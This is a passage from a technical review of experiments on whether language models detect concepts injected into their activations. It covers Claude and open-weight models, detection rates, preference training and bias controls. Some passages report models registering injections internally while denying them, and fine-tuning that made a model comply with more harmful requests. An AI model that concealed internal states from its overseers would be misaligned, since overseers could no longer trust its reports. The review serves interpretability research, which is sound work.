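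A third prompt was "Are you experiencing anything unusual?" Opus 4.1 answered yes on 20% of trials with nothing injected, and on 42% of 50 trials with concepts injected at the best layer with a strength of 2. Lindsey thought only two of those 50 answers suggested introspection. After an injection of "amphitheaters", the model described "architectural spaces layered within my processing" and then mentioned concert halls and amphitheaters. After an injection of "memories", it said that something was happening with memory, "like different textures of remembering".

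Some of the press misread this result. Dataconomy's *Anthropic study reveals AIs can't reliably explain their own thoughts* (2025) wrongly reported that with the simpler question "the success rate rose to 42 percent", which it called "less than a coin flip". The 42% is the share of trials on which the model said yes to a vague question, and it also said yes on 20% of trials without an injection. The success rate comparable to the main experiment's 20% is 2 in 50, or 4%, so the model did much worse with the simpler question. The two 20% figures are easy to confuse but unrelated. A coin flip is also the wrong comparison for both experiments. To succeed in the main experiment, the model has to name a concept that the prompt never mentions, such as "origami", so guessing would succeed far less than half the time.

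The injections made the model say yes more often. It may have weakly detected a disturbance that it could not identify, or the vectors may merely have made it more willing to agree that something was unusual. The answers are consistent with both explanations. The lack of false reports on control trials depended heavily on the prompt. With the standard prompt, the model never reported an injected thought when there was none, but when asked a vaguer question, it reported unusual experiences on one in five control trials. Lindsey concludes that the explanation in the standard prompt improves the model's ability to detect injections, and that some of the ability may remain without it.

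His last variant addresses the possibility that, in the main experiment, the vector only makes the model more likely to talk about a concept, such as bread. The standard prompt calls for naming a concept only after a "yes". If the model plans its answer a few words ahead, it could say "yes" because that leads to mentioning bread. The early "I notice" would then be the first step of that plan, and the model would not have detected anything.

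To test this, Lindsey changed the end of the prompt to ask a model that detects nothing to "tell me about a concept of your choice". A model that merely tended to talk about bread could now do so without claiming to have detected anything. If that tendency explained the original result, the success rate should have fallen. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection in nine of 50 trials (18%), compared with about ten before, and its answers looked much the same.

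This is good evidence against the simplest form of the suspicion, but it is less decisive against weaker forms. Nine successes in 50 trials are compatible with a true rate from about 9% to 31%, so a moderate drop could have gone unnoticed. Answering "yes" may also still have led more naturally to the concept, since an answer that begins with "yes" must name a concept straight away, while one that begins with "no" gives a denial and then has to change the subject before naming one.

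### Newer Claude models

Anthropic has since superseded all of these models, and its 2026 releases include Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) reports a later experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which Anthropic researchers injected concepts while the model processed the user's message. They started the model's answer for it with a claim that it had detected an injected thought, and the model then named the right concept on most trials. This result should be compared with the forced identification rates, which also measure only naming, and not with Lindsey's 20%. With no injection, the word Sonnet 4.5 was most likely to produce at that point was "elephant", one of the two words that the helpful-only Opus 4 favoured.

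Outsiders cannot check these figures because Anthropic does not publish Claude's parameters. In *LLM Introspection*, Shiller (2026) reviews a year of such experiments and finds the results "fairly messy". He argues that other factors can account for much of what looks like introspection in open-weight models, and that it is now up to researchers with special access to show that their own models are different.

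## Repeating the detection test on open-weight models

Only Anthropic can alter Claude's activations, so outsiders have repeated Lindsey's experiment on open-weight models. Their results can show whether the effect exists outside Claude, but they can't confirm or refute the 20% detection rate for Opus 4.1, because another model may have more of the ability or none of it. Some developers also publish versions of their models from partway through training, so outsiders can find out when the effect appears.

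### A model that answers "no"

Vogel (2025), in *Small Models Can Introspect, Too*, tested Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an Alibaba model for writing code. Vogel injected a vector for "cat" during the first exchange of a conversation, removed it, and then asked whether the model detected an injected thought in its previous message. The model answered no, but the probability of "yes" as the next word was 0.52% with the injection, compared with 0.15% without it.

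Vogel then added a passage to the prompt stating that the model could introspect, explaining how information from earlier tokens reaches later ones, and quoting the abstract of Lindsey's paper. With this passage, injecting "cat" raised the probability of "yes" to 53%, and injecting "bread" raised it to 20%. The probability of "yes" stayed at practically 0% for questions with an obvious "no" answer, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment.

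| Text added to the prompt | "Yes" without injection | "Yes" with "cat" injected | Odds of "yes" multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.150% | 0.522% | 3.5 |
| Explanation and abstract | 0.757% | 53.125% | 149 |
| The same, but with the wrong location for the injection | 3.296% | 22.266% | 8 |
| Meaningless Latin filler of the same length | 0.020% | 4.199% | 219 |

The filler raised "yes" to only 4%, so Vogel concludes that the prompt's extra length doesn't account for the whole improvement. But the odds in the last column suggest that length matters more than the percentages imply, since the injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by even more with the filler than with the explanation. This may be because a longer message gives the vector more tokens to act on. The explanation seems to have helped mainly by making "yes" less unlikely before the injection, so that multiplying the odds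 by a similar factor could raise its probability above 50%.

Vogel also takes it as evidence of introspection that false information about the injection's location made the model worse at detecting the injection. A larger experiment in *Latent Introspection*, which Vogel wrote with three colleagues, makes this interpretation doubtful. They combined four descriptions of the injection with six choices of background text. Telling the model, falsely, that they had retrained its weights worked about as well as telling it the truth. The best combination, filler followed by a vague question about whether some concept seemed especially salient, had a balanced accuracy of 84%. The correct description with no background text scored 50.1%, which is practically chance.

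The explanatory text that helped another model lowered Llama-3.3-70B's balanced accuracy from 75% to 38%. A score below 50% means the model gave "yes" a higher probability on control trials than on injected ones.

### Five hundred concepts

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (March 2026), Uzay Macar, Li Yang and colleagues ran a much larger replication, scoring the models' written answers as Lindsey had. Lindsey was one of their advisers, so the work isn't fully independent of his. They injected 500 concepts into Gemma3-27B, with 100 trials per concept. They focused on this model because public tools exist for examining its internal features. It also did best among the open models of similar size that they tried, so its results are probably better than typical.

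Gemma reported an injection on 38% of injected trials and never on controls. When it reported one, it named the right concept about half to two thirds of the time. This implies an introspection rate of roughly 18% to 25%, close to Lindsey's figure for Opus 4.1. The similarity may be a coincidence, since the two experiments used different concepts and judges, but Gemma's results show that the effect isn't unique to Claude.

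Gemma's detection rate varied widely between concepts. It detected 55 of the 500 concepts on at least 90% of trials and never detected 63. It always noticed "garlic" and nearly always "chocolate" and "trees", but never "irony", "karma", "silk" or "mirrors". Macar and colleagues observe that the concepts it noticed most tend to be concrete and rich in sensory detail. Opus 4.1 did best with abstract nouns, so what makes a concept noticeable seems to differ between models. Some of Gemma's failures resemble the "ocean" answer. With "irony" injected, it denied detecting anything and then compared itself to a character in a philosophical joke.

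### Seven ways of asking

Macar and colleagues also tried seven prompts on Gemma3-27B and the larger Qwen3-235B, keeping the layer and strength fixed for each model.

| Prompt | What the experimenter changes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Nothing; this is Lindsey's standard prompt | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Alternative | Invites a model that detects nothing to discuss any concept it likes | Moderate detection, no false positives |
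| Skeptical | Gives the share of injected trials as 20% instead of 50% and asks for caution | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Anti-reward | Rewards detection but penalises any mention of a concept | Moderate detection, no false positives |
| Structured | Demands a fixed format, "Detection: Yes/No" | Gemma detects far less; Qwen3-235B does not |
| Hints | Compares an injection to a strong association or a word on the tip of the tongue | Less detection, more false positives |
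| Unprompted | Doesn't mention injections and asks whether the model notices anything unusual | Less detection, more false positives |

The last row matches Lindsey's results with Opus 4.1, which also made false reports when he asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. The failure of the hints is more surprising, because they give the model more information about what to look for. Perhaps a model reports a strong association more readily than an "injected thought", which is a narrower claim, because almost any state can count as a strong association.

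The alternative and anti-reward prompts test whether a model says "yes" only as a pretext for talking about the injected concept. Lindsey had already used the alternative prompt on Opus 4.1. The anti-reward prompt is a stronger test because it gives a model inclined to talk about an injected concept, such as bread, a reason not to. Both models still detected injections with this prompt. Neither falsely reported an injection on control trials, so the promised reward alone wasn't enough to produce a "yes".

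This is good evidence against the pretext explanation, but it doesn't rule out the simpler possibility that the vector directly raises the score of "yes". A penalty in the prompt can only affect what the model does with its instructions, so it wouldn't prevent this effect.

### Changing who does the reporting

In the standard format, the model answers as the Assistant. Macar and colleagues tested whether Gemma's detection depends on this role by presenting the experiment in five other ways.

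Three of these changes made detection less frequent but left the false positive rate at 0%. In one, they kept the user and assistant roles but wrote the dialogue as plain text, without the special formatting the model saw in training. In another, they reversed the roles, so that the "user" had to detect the injection. In the third, they removed the roles and had the model continue plain text.

The other two changes led the model to report injections that hadn't happened. One presented the experiment as a dialogue between Alice, a researcher, and Bob, an AI. The other asked the model to write a scene in which an AI reports on its internal state. A likely reason is that a false report isn't a mistake in fiction. A scene in which an AI finds a foreign thought in its mind is also more interesting than one in which it finds nothing, so the model has reason to write it with or without an injection.

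Gemma can therefore detect injections without playing the Assistant, although it does so best in that role. Whether it makes false reports seems to depend on whether it treats the question as one with a true answer.

### When the ability appears in training

Lindsey found no base model with a net score above zero. Macar and colleagues found the same in Gemma3-27B's base model, which claimed to notice an injection about as often on control trials (42%) as on injected trials at strengths up to 4 (40% to 42%). The finished model scored 38 points above its false positive rate.

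Google has not released the versions of Gemma between these two, so Macar and colleagues tested OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI with public checkpoints from every stage of training. After pre-training, its developers used supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce example answers. They then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains it on pairs of a better and a worse answer to the same request, followed by reinforcement learning. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned model both made many false claims of detection and could not tell injected trials from controls. The false positive rate fell to about zero only after DPO, and the model still detected some injections.

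For each pair, DPO minimises

−log σ(β[(log p(better) − log p₀(better)) − (log p(worse) − log p₀(worse))])

Here p is the probability that the model gives an answer, and p₀ is the probability given by a frozen copy of the model from before this training. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to the copy. The loss falls when the better answer becomes more probable relative to the worse one. Supervised fine-tuning has no second term for the worse answer, so it doesn't show the model what to avoid.

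Macar and colleagues further trained the fine-tuned version of OLMo in several ways, using the same 5,000 pairs each time, to find out which part of DPO matters.

| Training | Detection rate minus false positive rate (points) | Introspection rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (fine-tuned version as released) | −11.5 | 1.7% |
| DPO | +14.4 | 7.0% |
| A different loss that also contrasts the two answers | +14.3 | 6.8% |
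| DPO with "better" and "worse" assigned at random | +0.6 | 3.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers | −13.5 | 4.6% |
| DPO with "better" and "worse" reversed | −21.8 | 1.0% |

The effect requires both a contrast between answers and a preference for the better one. It disappears with random labels, which keep the contrast but remove that preference. Applying DPO directly to the base model gave 8.4 points, so supervised fine-tuning isn't necessary. The strongly negative scores probably arise because the judge counts garbled answers as "no". Injections garble some answers, so a model that says "yes" indiscriminately will seem to do so less often on injected trials.

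The last column suggests that DPO mainly teaches the model to say "no" when there is nothing to report. Supervised fine-tuning on the better answers produced an introspection rate of 4.6%, higher than the 3.5% of OLMo's official DPO version. The injected concept evidently affected the answers even without preference training, but the model also made so many false claims that a "yes" was worthless as evidence. This fits the circuit that Macar and colleagues later traced in Gemma, in which an injection suppresses a default "no".

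The content of the pairs seems to matter little. Training on pairs about mathematics alone gave 7.8 points, and pairs in various languages gave 14.9, although neither kind has an obvious connection to injected thoughts. Pairs about safety, which might have taught the model how to talk about itself, gave only 3.8. Macar and colleagues don't know why preference training has this effect. It may discourage unfounded claims in general, including the claim "I detect an injected thought" on a control trial.

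The result also depends on β. OLMo's 14.4 points came with β at 0.1, and at 0.5 the model showed no discrimination. When Macar and colleagues applied DPO to Gemma's base model, the best of three settings gained only 4.6 points, compared with the finished model's 38. Preference training may be what first makes detection possible, but most of Gemma's ability must come from something else in Google's post-training, which outsiders can't reproduce.

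### Models that failed the test

Singh and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether models can tell an injection from a manipulated prompt, but they first repeated the simpler detection test on five models. Llama-3.1-70B reproduced the effect, and so did Qwen3-32B with one of two wordings. Gemma3-27B reported 11% of injections, far fewer than in Macar and colleagues' experiment, and Llama-3.1-8B showed the effect only weakly. On every injected trial, Qwen2.5-72B answered that there was no injection, even at the best layer and strength they could find.

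Yet in *Latent Introspection*, the same Qwen2.5-72B reached a balanced accuracy of 89% with the explanatory text. That experiment measured the probability of "yes", gave the model more encouragement and injected the vector across many layers at once. Singh and colleagues scored the model's stated choice and injected a unit vector, scaled by at most 8, at one layer. Their injections may have been too weak for this model, or it may have detected them without changing its answer, so their null result doesn't show that the model can't detect injections.

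Llama 3.1 405B has a similarly mixed record. The LessWrong post *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* reports no successes by Lindsey's criteria in 400 injected trials. At low strengths, the model wrote coherently but didn't mention the concept, and at high strengths it named the concept in the middle of nonsense. The author tentatively attributes the ability to Anthropic's particular post-training at the scale of its largest models. But the experiment tested only two concepts, "love" and "all caps", on a compressed version of the model, and the author acknowledges that either limitation could explain the failure.

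The choice of layers may be a better explanation. Lederman and Mahowald tested 821 concepts on the same model and found that it detected 32% of injections at layer 30 and named 13% correctly, counting only coherent answers. It detected 4% at layer 70 and named fewer than 1% correctly at layer 80. The experiments in the post used layers 70, 84, 90 and 100, following Lindsey's finding that Claude models do best when the injection comes about two thirds of the way through the layers.

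## Injections that models register but deny

When a model answers "no" after an injection, it may not have noticed anything, or it may have registered the injection but still answered "no". The detection rate cannot separate these cases. Psychologists face the same problem in hearing tests, so they distinguish a listener's sensitivity (how differently a tone and silence affect the listener) from the listener's threshold (how much evidence the listener needs before saying "yes"). Someone with good hearing and a high threshold can report as few tones as someone with poor hearing.

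Chat assistants probably have a high threshold for answering "yes" to "Do you detect an injected thought?" *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026), which measured how often 115 models deny being conscious, attributes replies such as "As an AI, I don't have feelings or consciousness" to post-training, although measuring answers cannot show where this habit came from. A model with this habit will tend to answer "no" to the injection question whatever its activations contain. In the instructions for their judge model, Macar and colleagues list as a failure the reply that the model has no thoughts and so cannot detect injected ones.

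### A trace in the cache

In *Latent Introspection* (February 2026, revised in November), Pearson-Vogel and colleagues tested whether Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, the model that Vogel had tested earlier, detects injections that it denies. As in Vogel's experiment, they injected a concept only while the model processed the first exchange, then removed the vector and asked about the injection. The injection could therefore affect the answer only through the cache. They used nine concepts, such as "bread", "fear" and "truth". They started the model's answer with "The answer is" and recorded the probability that the next word was "yes". The model wrote nothing before that word, so it could not have inferred the injection from its own output.

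When the model had only an accurate description of the experiment, its average probability of answering "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. Anyone who sampled answers would have seen "no" on about 997 of 1,000 injected trials and concluded that the model detects nothing. The researchers then added an explanatory text like the one Vogel had used, which raised the probability of "yes" to 39.9% on injected trials and 0.8% on controls.

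The text must have done more than make the model more likely to say "yes" in general. It multiplied the odds of "yes" on control trials by about four, and the same effect on injected trials would have raised the probability of "yes" from 0.3% to only about 1.2%. Injection multiplied the odds of "yes" by about 80 with the text, compared with about 1.5 without the text.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues used the logit lens to find out where the model's "no" comes from. This method applies the model's output step to an intermediate layer to see which tokens the model would predict from there. They had injected the vectors at layers 21 to 42 of 64. A difference between injected and control trials appeared around layer 48, peaked around layers 60 to 62, and fell sharply in the last two layers. *latent introspection and other open source introspection*, the same team's post about an earlier version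 of the paper, reports that with the best prompts, readings from the best layers separated injected trials from controls almost perfectly. Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B also lost much of the signal in their final layers.

The post compares the model to an ecosystem of circuits, some of which make claims of introspection less likely while others make them more likely. On this view, even a shift from 0.2% to 0.3% in the probability of "yes" matters, because a circuit that promotes "yes" only after an injection is responding to the injection, even if the model still answers "no". vgel and colleagues add that Lindsey's 20% may therefore be a lower bound on the signal inside Claude.

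The model may be hiding a belief, but the logit lens cannot establish this, because an earlier layer's prediction is an unfinished result and the last layers also help produce the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues offer three explanations for the late drop, none of which they tested. Post-training may penalise claims to unusual abilities. Pre-training may make such claims unlikely, because few texts contain them. Or the question may be so unfamiliar that the model defaults to a cautious "no".

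A control tested whether any disturbance of the same size would have the same effect. Averaged over 16 prompts, random vectors of matching length raised the probability of "yes" by 0.24 percentage points, while concept vectors raised it by 21.1. With the accurate description, injections moved the answers to plain factual questions by less than 0.2 points, but moved the answers to questions that invite mistakes, such as whether most spiders have six legs, by up to 25.8 points. Injections may therefore work partly by weakening a confident "no", as *Introspection or entropy?* (2026) argues. Questions for which the probability of "yes" starts near 0% can hide this effect.

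### Picking the concept from a list

Qwen2.5-Coder-32B could not name the injected concepts in its own words, so the researchers gave it a numbered list of the nine concepts plus "no injection" and asked for the number of the concept they had injected. They shuffled the list for every trial and again read the answer from intermediate layers.

They scored the result by mutual information, which measures how much the model's answer reveals about the injected concept:

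I = H(answer) − H(answer | injected concept)

H is entropy, the uncertainty about the model's answer, measured in bits. The first term is the uncertainty for someone who doesn't know which concept the researchers injected, and the second is what remains for someone who does. If the model gives the same mixture of answers whatever the injection, the two terms are equal and the mutual information is zero. If it always picks the injected concept from nine equally frequent ones, the mutual information is log₂ 9, or 3.17 bits. One bit is what you learn from being told which half of a list contains the right item.

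With the accurate description alone, the mutual information was 0.61 bits. The explanatory text raised it to 1.05 bits, a third of the maximum. The model's choice from the list therefore depended on which concept the researchers had injected, which would not happen if the injection only added noise or only pushed the model towards "yes". The vector also could not have produced this result just by making the model more likely to write "love", since the right answer is a digit that changes from trial to trial.

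Most of the information comes from a few concepts, as these figures for the prompt with the explanatory text show.

| Concept | Probability of choosing it when injected | Average probability across all nine injections |
|---|---|---|
| Programming | 99.7% | 43.0% |
| Truth | 95.6% | 32.1% |
| Love | 38.9% | 4.8% |
| Fear | 10.2% | 1.6% |
| Death | 5.9% | 10.7% |
| Cats | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Bread | 0.2% | 0.2% |

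Averaged over all nine concepts, the model gave the right answer a probability of about 30%, compared with 11% for guessing. It nearly always chose "programming" when that was right, but it also chose it very often when it was wrong, perhaps because the model was built to write code. Its choices did not usefully indicate when "bread" had been injected.

The result also doesn't show that the model recognises an injection. If some activity related to love lingers in the cache, later layers can match it to the word "love" in the list and produce the number beside it, without representing that anyone put it there. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept this limit and claim only "concept-specific intervention reporting". In their data, the mutual information was highest, at 1.66 bits, when the prompt used poetic language about concepts that echo and linger, yet with that kind of prompt the model's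 "yes" or "no" was no better than chance.

In this model, prompts that made "yes" more likely after an injection also tended to make the concept easier to read (a correlation of 0.68 across prompts), which suggested that both depend on the same ability. The two larger models showed no significant correlation. The effect did not clearly extend to a more worrying kind of state. Injecting a vector from a version of the model that narrow fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned raised the probability of "yes" by 2.0 points on average. The same injection raised it by 16.6 points on factual and opinion questions without a clear answer.

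### Making the model less inclined to deny

If trained denial hides detections, weakening it should reveal them. Macar and colleagues weakened Gemma3-27B's tendency to refuse requests and repeated Lindsey's test. The detection rate rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, the introspection rate from 4.6% to 24.1%, and the false positive rate from 0% to 7.3%. They had halved the injection strength because the altered model wrote garbled text at higher strengths, so the starting detection rate was below the 38% they found earlier. The same change helped four other models, though the best improvement in OLMo was only about 15 points.

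The hearing-test distinction between sensitivity and threshold helps to interpret these numbers. Suppose that the evidence for an injection varies from trial to trial along a bell curve, that an injection shifts this curve upwards without changing its width, and that the model answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. The detection and false positive rates before and after refusal was weakened then fit the same sensitivity, provided that the original false positive rate was about 0.1% rather than exactly zero. Weakening refusal may therefore have lowered only the threshold. If so, the evidence was already present in Gemma before the change, but the higher detection rate came with more false positives. If half of the trials contained an injection, about one in ten of the altered model's "yes" answers would be wrong.

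In a second test, Macar and colleagues changed how five models had learned to describe themselves, by training them on pairs of answers in which the better one affirmed inner states and the worse one denied them. In one version, the better answer claimed feelings outright. In another, it claimed only that something in the model plays the same role as a feeling. At a strength of 2, the first version improved detection in four models and the second in all five, with false positive rates near zero. Training the models to write emotionally also produced more claims of detection, but the false positive rate rose sharply. Training them to hedge had no effect. The improvement therefore seems to depend on whether a model has learned to affirm or deny inner states, not on whether it sounds introspective.

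These two experiments are the best evidence that something in the models was hiding an existing ability, because neither gave the models examples of injections to learn from. But trained denial cannot simply be hiding an ability that base models already had. The earlier comparison of training stages showed that base models claim to notice injections about as often when there are none as when there are. Post-training makes "no" the usual answer, and a "yes" becomes evidence of an injection only after that.

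### Uncovering an ability or installing one

Training a model on injections themselves raises detection rates further, but the result is harder to interpret because the training may teach the model a new ability.

The smallest intervention of this kind is a bias vector, a fixed list of numbers that researchers add at one layer on every trial. Macar and colleagues trained one on 400 concepts and tested it on 100 others. It raised Gemma's detection rate by 74.7 points and its introspection rate by 54.7 points, with no false positives. A lower threshold for reporting an injection would probably have produced some false positives on its own, so the vector seems to have improved the model's sensitivity as well.

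The bias vector is the same whether or not a concept is injected, so it carries no information about whether an injection has occurred or which concept it contains. The model's unchanged parameters must detect the injection and identify the concept. Macar and colleagues conclude that the vector mainly amplifies existing components and makes the model more assertive in its reports. This is a good argument that the necessary information and most of the mechanism were present before training. It leaves open whether the mechanism detected injections then, since adding a constant vector can also give an existing computation a new use.

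Full fine-tuning has a much larger effect. In *Steering Awareness*, Fonseca Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven open-weight models on 500 concepts, including trials with random vectors and trials with no injection, on which the right answer was "no", and then tested them on 121 new concepts. The best model, Qwen2.5-32B, detected 95.5% of injections, up from 7.9% before training, and named the right concept on 71.2% of trials. Llama 3 8B detected only 43.3%. No model reported an injection on trials without one.

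The trained models had learned to recognise a particular kind of vector. Fonseca Rivera and Africa tested their version of Gemma 2 9B on vectors of equal length that they had computed in other ways. It detected 64% to 96% of those that pointed in roughly the same direction as the training vectors, but only 1% of those computed by principal component analysis, which pointed in quite different directions. If training had uncovered a general ability to notice disturbances, detection should not depend so much on how the vector was computed.

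Their analysis of this model nonetheless suggests that training built the detector on processing the model already had. As an injected vector passes through later layers, its effect gradually turns towards one shared direction, which leads the trained model to report an injection. The untrained model also transforms injected vectors in a regular way, which a simple formula predicts almost as well as it does for the trained model. But the result doesn't trigger a report, even when the researchers insert it into the trained model. They conclude that fine-tuning "retargets a pre-existing computation". That computation need not have been introspective, though, because any network whose layers pass information on will carry the effects of a disturbance forward. Before training, this model lacked a link from those effects to the word "yes".

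The training also had side effects. Gemma's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 82.8% to 13.0%. Qwen2.5-32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without an injection, up from 1%. This increase in compliance fits the finding that weaker refusal is associated with more detection, but other kinds of fine-tuning also weaken refusal, so the weaker refusal and the increased detection may have separate causes.

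In *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)*, Hahami, Sinha and Jain trained Llama-1B, which initially showed no ability to locate an injected concept. When they injected a concept into one of ten sentences and asked the model which one, its accuracy averaged 9.6% across layers and strengths, slightly below the 10% expected from guessing. Training raised this to 60.6%, while training with random vectors instead of concept vectors raised it only to 14.9%. The researchers write that training "unlocks" a capacity, and they cite the model's improvement on a task it was not trained on, identifying which of two sentences received the stronger injection. Accuracy on that task rose from 30.2% to 52.2%, but guessing would give 50%. The trained model was always right at its best settings, so some of what it learned did transfer, though not reliably. The training may have installed a mechanism suited mainly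 to the first task instead of revealing a general capacity.

Success after training therefore doesn't show that a model was withholding a report beforehand. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) gives an example with injected pain states. The injected state changed the model's behaviour, researchers could still decode it at the point where the answer forms, and they could train the model to name it without error. Before training, however, none of the ways they asked the model produced more reports than matched controls did, apart from one excess of 2.2 percentage points. Training could connect the information to an answer, but nothing indicates that the connection existed before.

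## Whether injection merely pushes the model towards yes

An injection could make a model correctly answer "yes" to "Do you detect an injected thought?" without the model detecting anything. Suppose that adding a concept vector raises the logit of "yes" relative to "no" on every question. The model would then sometimes answer "yes" to the detection question, but it would also be more likely to answer "yes" to "Is the Earth flat?", so its correct answer would not be evidence of detection.

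This bias is hard to spot from answers alone, because a push changes an answer only if the model was already close to giving the other one. Let d be the logit of "yes" minus the logit of "no". If we ignore all other tokens, the probability of "yes" is 1/(1 + e^−d), which is 50% when d is 0. In the invented example below, an injection adds 3 to d on both questions.

| Question | Logits of "yes" and "no" without injection | d without injection | d with injection | Probability of "yes" |
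|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do you detect an injected thought? | 3 and 5 | −2 | +1 | Rises from 12% to 73% |
| Is the Earth flat? | 2 and 10 | −8 | −5 | Rises from 0.03% to 0.7% |

The injection shifts d equally on the detection question and the question of whether the Earth is flat. After it, the model usually reports an injected thought but still almost never says that the Earth is flat. A researcher who looked only at the answers would wrongly conclude that the injection affects only the detection question.

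### Lindsey's control questions

To test whether concept vectors make the model more inclined to agree or less sure of its "no", Lindsey injected the same vectors into Opus 4.1 while asking 20 unrelated questions whose correct answer is "no". Ten were factual, such as "Do snakes have eyelids?", and ten were about the model, such as "Do you get tired?" The injections did not make the model say "yes" more often. At high strengths the model gave garbled answers that were neither "yes" nor "no", but this did not happen at a strength of 2, the strength used in the main experiment.

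The control rules out a bias strong enough to change the answers to such questions, but a smaller bias could still affect the detection question. Opus 4.1's false positive rate could be as high as 3%, which corresponds to a d of about −3.5. At that rate, an injection that added 3.5 to d would make the model say "yes" half the time. On a question where d starts at −7, the same injection would raise the probability of "yes" only from 0.1% to 3%, which is easy to miss. The questions about the model are better controls, since a model is probably less certain that it doesn't get tired than that Australia is smaller than Asia. But Lindsey doesn't report logits, so we can't tell how close any of the answers came to changing.

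### Small models that shift on every question

In *Introspection or confusion?* (2025), Victor Godet measured d in a 22-billion-parameter Mistral model and in smaller Qwen and Llama models. Godet made an "all caps" vector by subtracting the activation on "Hi! How are you?" from the activation on "HI! HOW ARE YOU?" and added it at the last token of the prompt. Without an injection, the Mistral model always denied detecting an injected thought. A strong enough injection made it say "Yes", but d rose in much the same way when the question was "Do you believe that 1+1=3?" Changing the injection layer also affected d similarly for both questions. At a strength of about 6, the model answered "Yes" to the detection question and "No" to the arithmetic question, as in the invented example, so a control based on answers alone would have found no bias.

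Godet attributes the effect to confusion. If d is around zero on average, a disturbance that makes the model's answers noisier will tend to move a very negative d towards zero. Random vectors had a similar effect to the "all caps" vector, as this explanation predicts. Godet also objected that Lindsey had listed his control questions without presenting the results. The January 2026 version of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* plots these results, but as rates of "yes" answers.

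A commenter on Godet's post repeated the test on Google's Gemma 2 models with vectors made by Lindsey's method and got mixed results. In the 9-billion-parameter model, a "confusion" vector moved the answers to the detection and control questions together. In the 27-billion-parameter model, a "logic" vector moved the detection answer to "yes" while the control answer stayed below its starting level. These are single examples, but they suggest that a bias found with one vector may not apply to others.

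Hahami and colleagues compared the two kinds of question more systematically in Llama 3.1 8B, using ten concept vectors, eight layers and five strengths. On factual questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment, their strongest injection at the earliest layer raised d by 3.22, nearly the same as the 3.19 rise that produced the adjusted accuracy of 97.3% on the detection question. Across all 40 combinations of layer and strength, the shifts on the two kinds of question had a correlation of 0.999 and differed by 0.01 on average. The high accuracy therefore reflected a general shift towards "yes" and gave no evidence of detection.

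Confusion doesn't fully explain these results. When Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 8 or later, d fell slightly on both kinds of question. On the detection question, d started at −3.96, so the fall moved it further from zero. In this model, an injection seems to shift yes-or-no answers in a direction that depends on the layer.

### Why the results may differ

The simplest explanation is that the models differ. Hahami and colleagues suggest that detection may require a larger model than Llama 3.1 8B, though they add that stricter controls may be needed to find it in small models. When Singh and colleagues tested the same model, they found only a weak version of the standard detection effect, so there may have been little detection to find. Hahami and colleagues refute a score that counts any shift towards "yes" as detection, but they did not test a model that often says it notices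 injections.

The experimenters also injected in different places. Godet added the vector at the last token, where it directly alters the activation the model uses to compute its answer. Hahami and colleagues added it to an earlier sentence and found the largest shift at the first layer. Lindsey injected at a much later layer and kept injecting while the model answered. These choices could each change how much an injection affects yes-or-no answers in general. The injection strengths are not comparable across the experiments either.

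The choice between logits and answers matters most for judging Lindsey's control. Probabilities have the same weakness as answers, so the plain factual questions in *Latent Introspection*, on which the probability of "yes" barely changed, are a weak control. If that probability starts at 0.002%, an injection can multiply the odds of "yes" by 80, as it did on the detection question with the explanatory text, and still add less than 0.2 percentage points. The questions that invite mistakes are a more sensitive control. Their largest shift was 25.8 points, compared with 39.1 for questions about injections, but in several conditions they shifted more than the questions about injections did. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that an injection might cause a diffuse disturbance that happens to affect introspective questions more than factual ones.

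### Asking where the injection is

Hahami and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B two tasks with numerical answers, because a push towards "yes" cannot help a model choose between sentence 6 and sentence 7.

In the localization task, the researchers showed the model ten sentences and injected a concept into one of them. They started the model's answer with "Yes, I detect an injected thought. It is located in SENTENCE" and took the number with the highest logit as its choice. They injected the concept into each of the ten sentences in turn, so a preference for one number or one sentence could not raise the score. Accuracy reached 88% with injections at layer 2, compared with 10% for guessing, but was no better than chance with injections at layer 11 or later.

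In the strength task, they injected the same concept into two sentences at different strengths and asked the model which injection was stronger. They then swapped the strengths and asked again. Guessing would give 50% accuracy. With injections at layer 3, the model was right 83% of the time for strengths of 3 and 7, and 73% of the time for 2 and 6. With injections at layers 15 to 30, its accuracy averaged 47%.

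To find out why only early injections worked, Hahami and colleagues injected at layer 2 into one of five sentences and recorded how each attention head responded at the end of the prompt. In layer 3, all 32 heads increased their attention most to the injected sentence, on every trial. The answer took much longer to form, and the logit lens showed the right sentence on only 28% of trials at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20 (guessing would give 20%). The disturbance also faded from layer to layer. A late injection therefore leaves the model too few layers to turn the disturbance into an answer.

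This explanation could be consistent with Lindsey's finding that Opus 4.1 did best with injections about two thirds of the way through the model's layers. In the localization task, attention must carry the information from an earlier sentence to the end of the prompt. Lindsey kept injecting while the model wrote its answer, so attention had to carry the information across fewer tokens.

These results show that a model can use information about an injection even when its "yes" is pure bias. They don't show that it can tell an injected trial from a control, because the prefilled answer already states that there was an injection. The model might also choose whichever sentence stands out, without representing that anyone altered its activations. In later work, Godet found that a model also performed above chance on a task without yes-or-no answers, according to *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*.

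### Ten positions or none

*A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, which Jiahong Zou, Xiangkun Sun and colleagues published in September 2026, tests whether a model can both detect an injection and locate it. The prompt lists ten labeled words. The researchers inject a concept at one word or at none, and the model must answer with a label or "none". An injection that merely made the model more willing to report something would not help it pick the right word.

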